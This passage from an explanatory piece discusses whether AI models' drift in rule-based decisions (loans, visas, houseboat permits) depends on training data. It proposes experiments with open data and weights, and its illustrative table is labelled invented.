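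Even a full description of a model's final training might not be enough to predict whether a robustness finding will carry over to another domain. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about how they should behave, then gave both the same alignment training. The models adopted different values. So two developers could train their models on the same loan files and get different behaviour on visa files if the models' earlier training differed.

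### What open training data would allow

Outsiders can rarely test these explanations, because most developers do not publish their training data. Many publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training, but outsiders cannot tell from them how many loan decisions the training data included.

With the full data from every training stage, researchers could count how often each type of decision appeared. They would need to separate news about immigration from official guidance and from actual decisions that give reasons, and count copies of published bias tests. They could then measure drift in perhaps thirty domains, using rules of the same form, and see whether it was larger where decisions were rarer. A correlation would not prove that rarity caused the drift, because common decisions may also have clearer rules.

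A stronger test would be to train two models from scratch on the same data, but with all lending decisions removed for one of them. If only the model trained without them drifted on loan files, the missing examples would be the likely reason. This would be expensive, and a model small enough to be affordable might not apply the rules reliably.

Adding examples takes much less compute than removing them and requires only open weights. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the agents trained a model for about 30 minutes on a single processor for each method they tried. A researcher could make three copies of an open model that drifts on borderline cases in both lending and houseboat permits, then give each copy different training. The figures below are invented.

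| Additional training | Drift, loans | Drift, houseboats |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text | +8 points | +8 points |
| Loan decisions that ignore the story | 0 points | +7 points |
| The same decisions, with reasons for ignoring the story | 0 points | +1 point |

Given these results, a loan audit could not distinguish the second copy from the third, although only the third would suit the canal authority. The researcher should also check that each copy still approves waivers for documented hardship, because a copy that had learned to ignore hardship everywhere would pass both the loan and houseboat tests.
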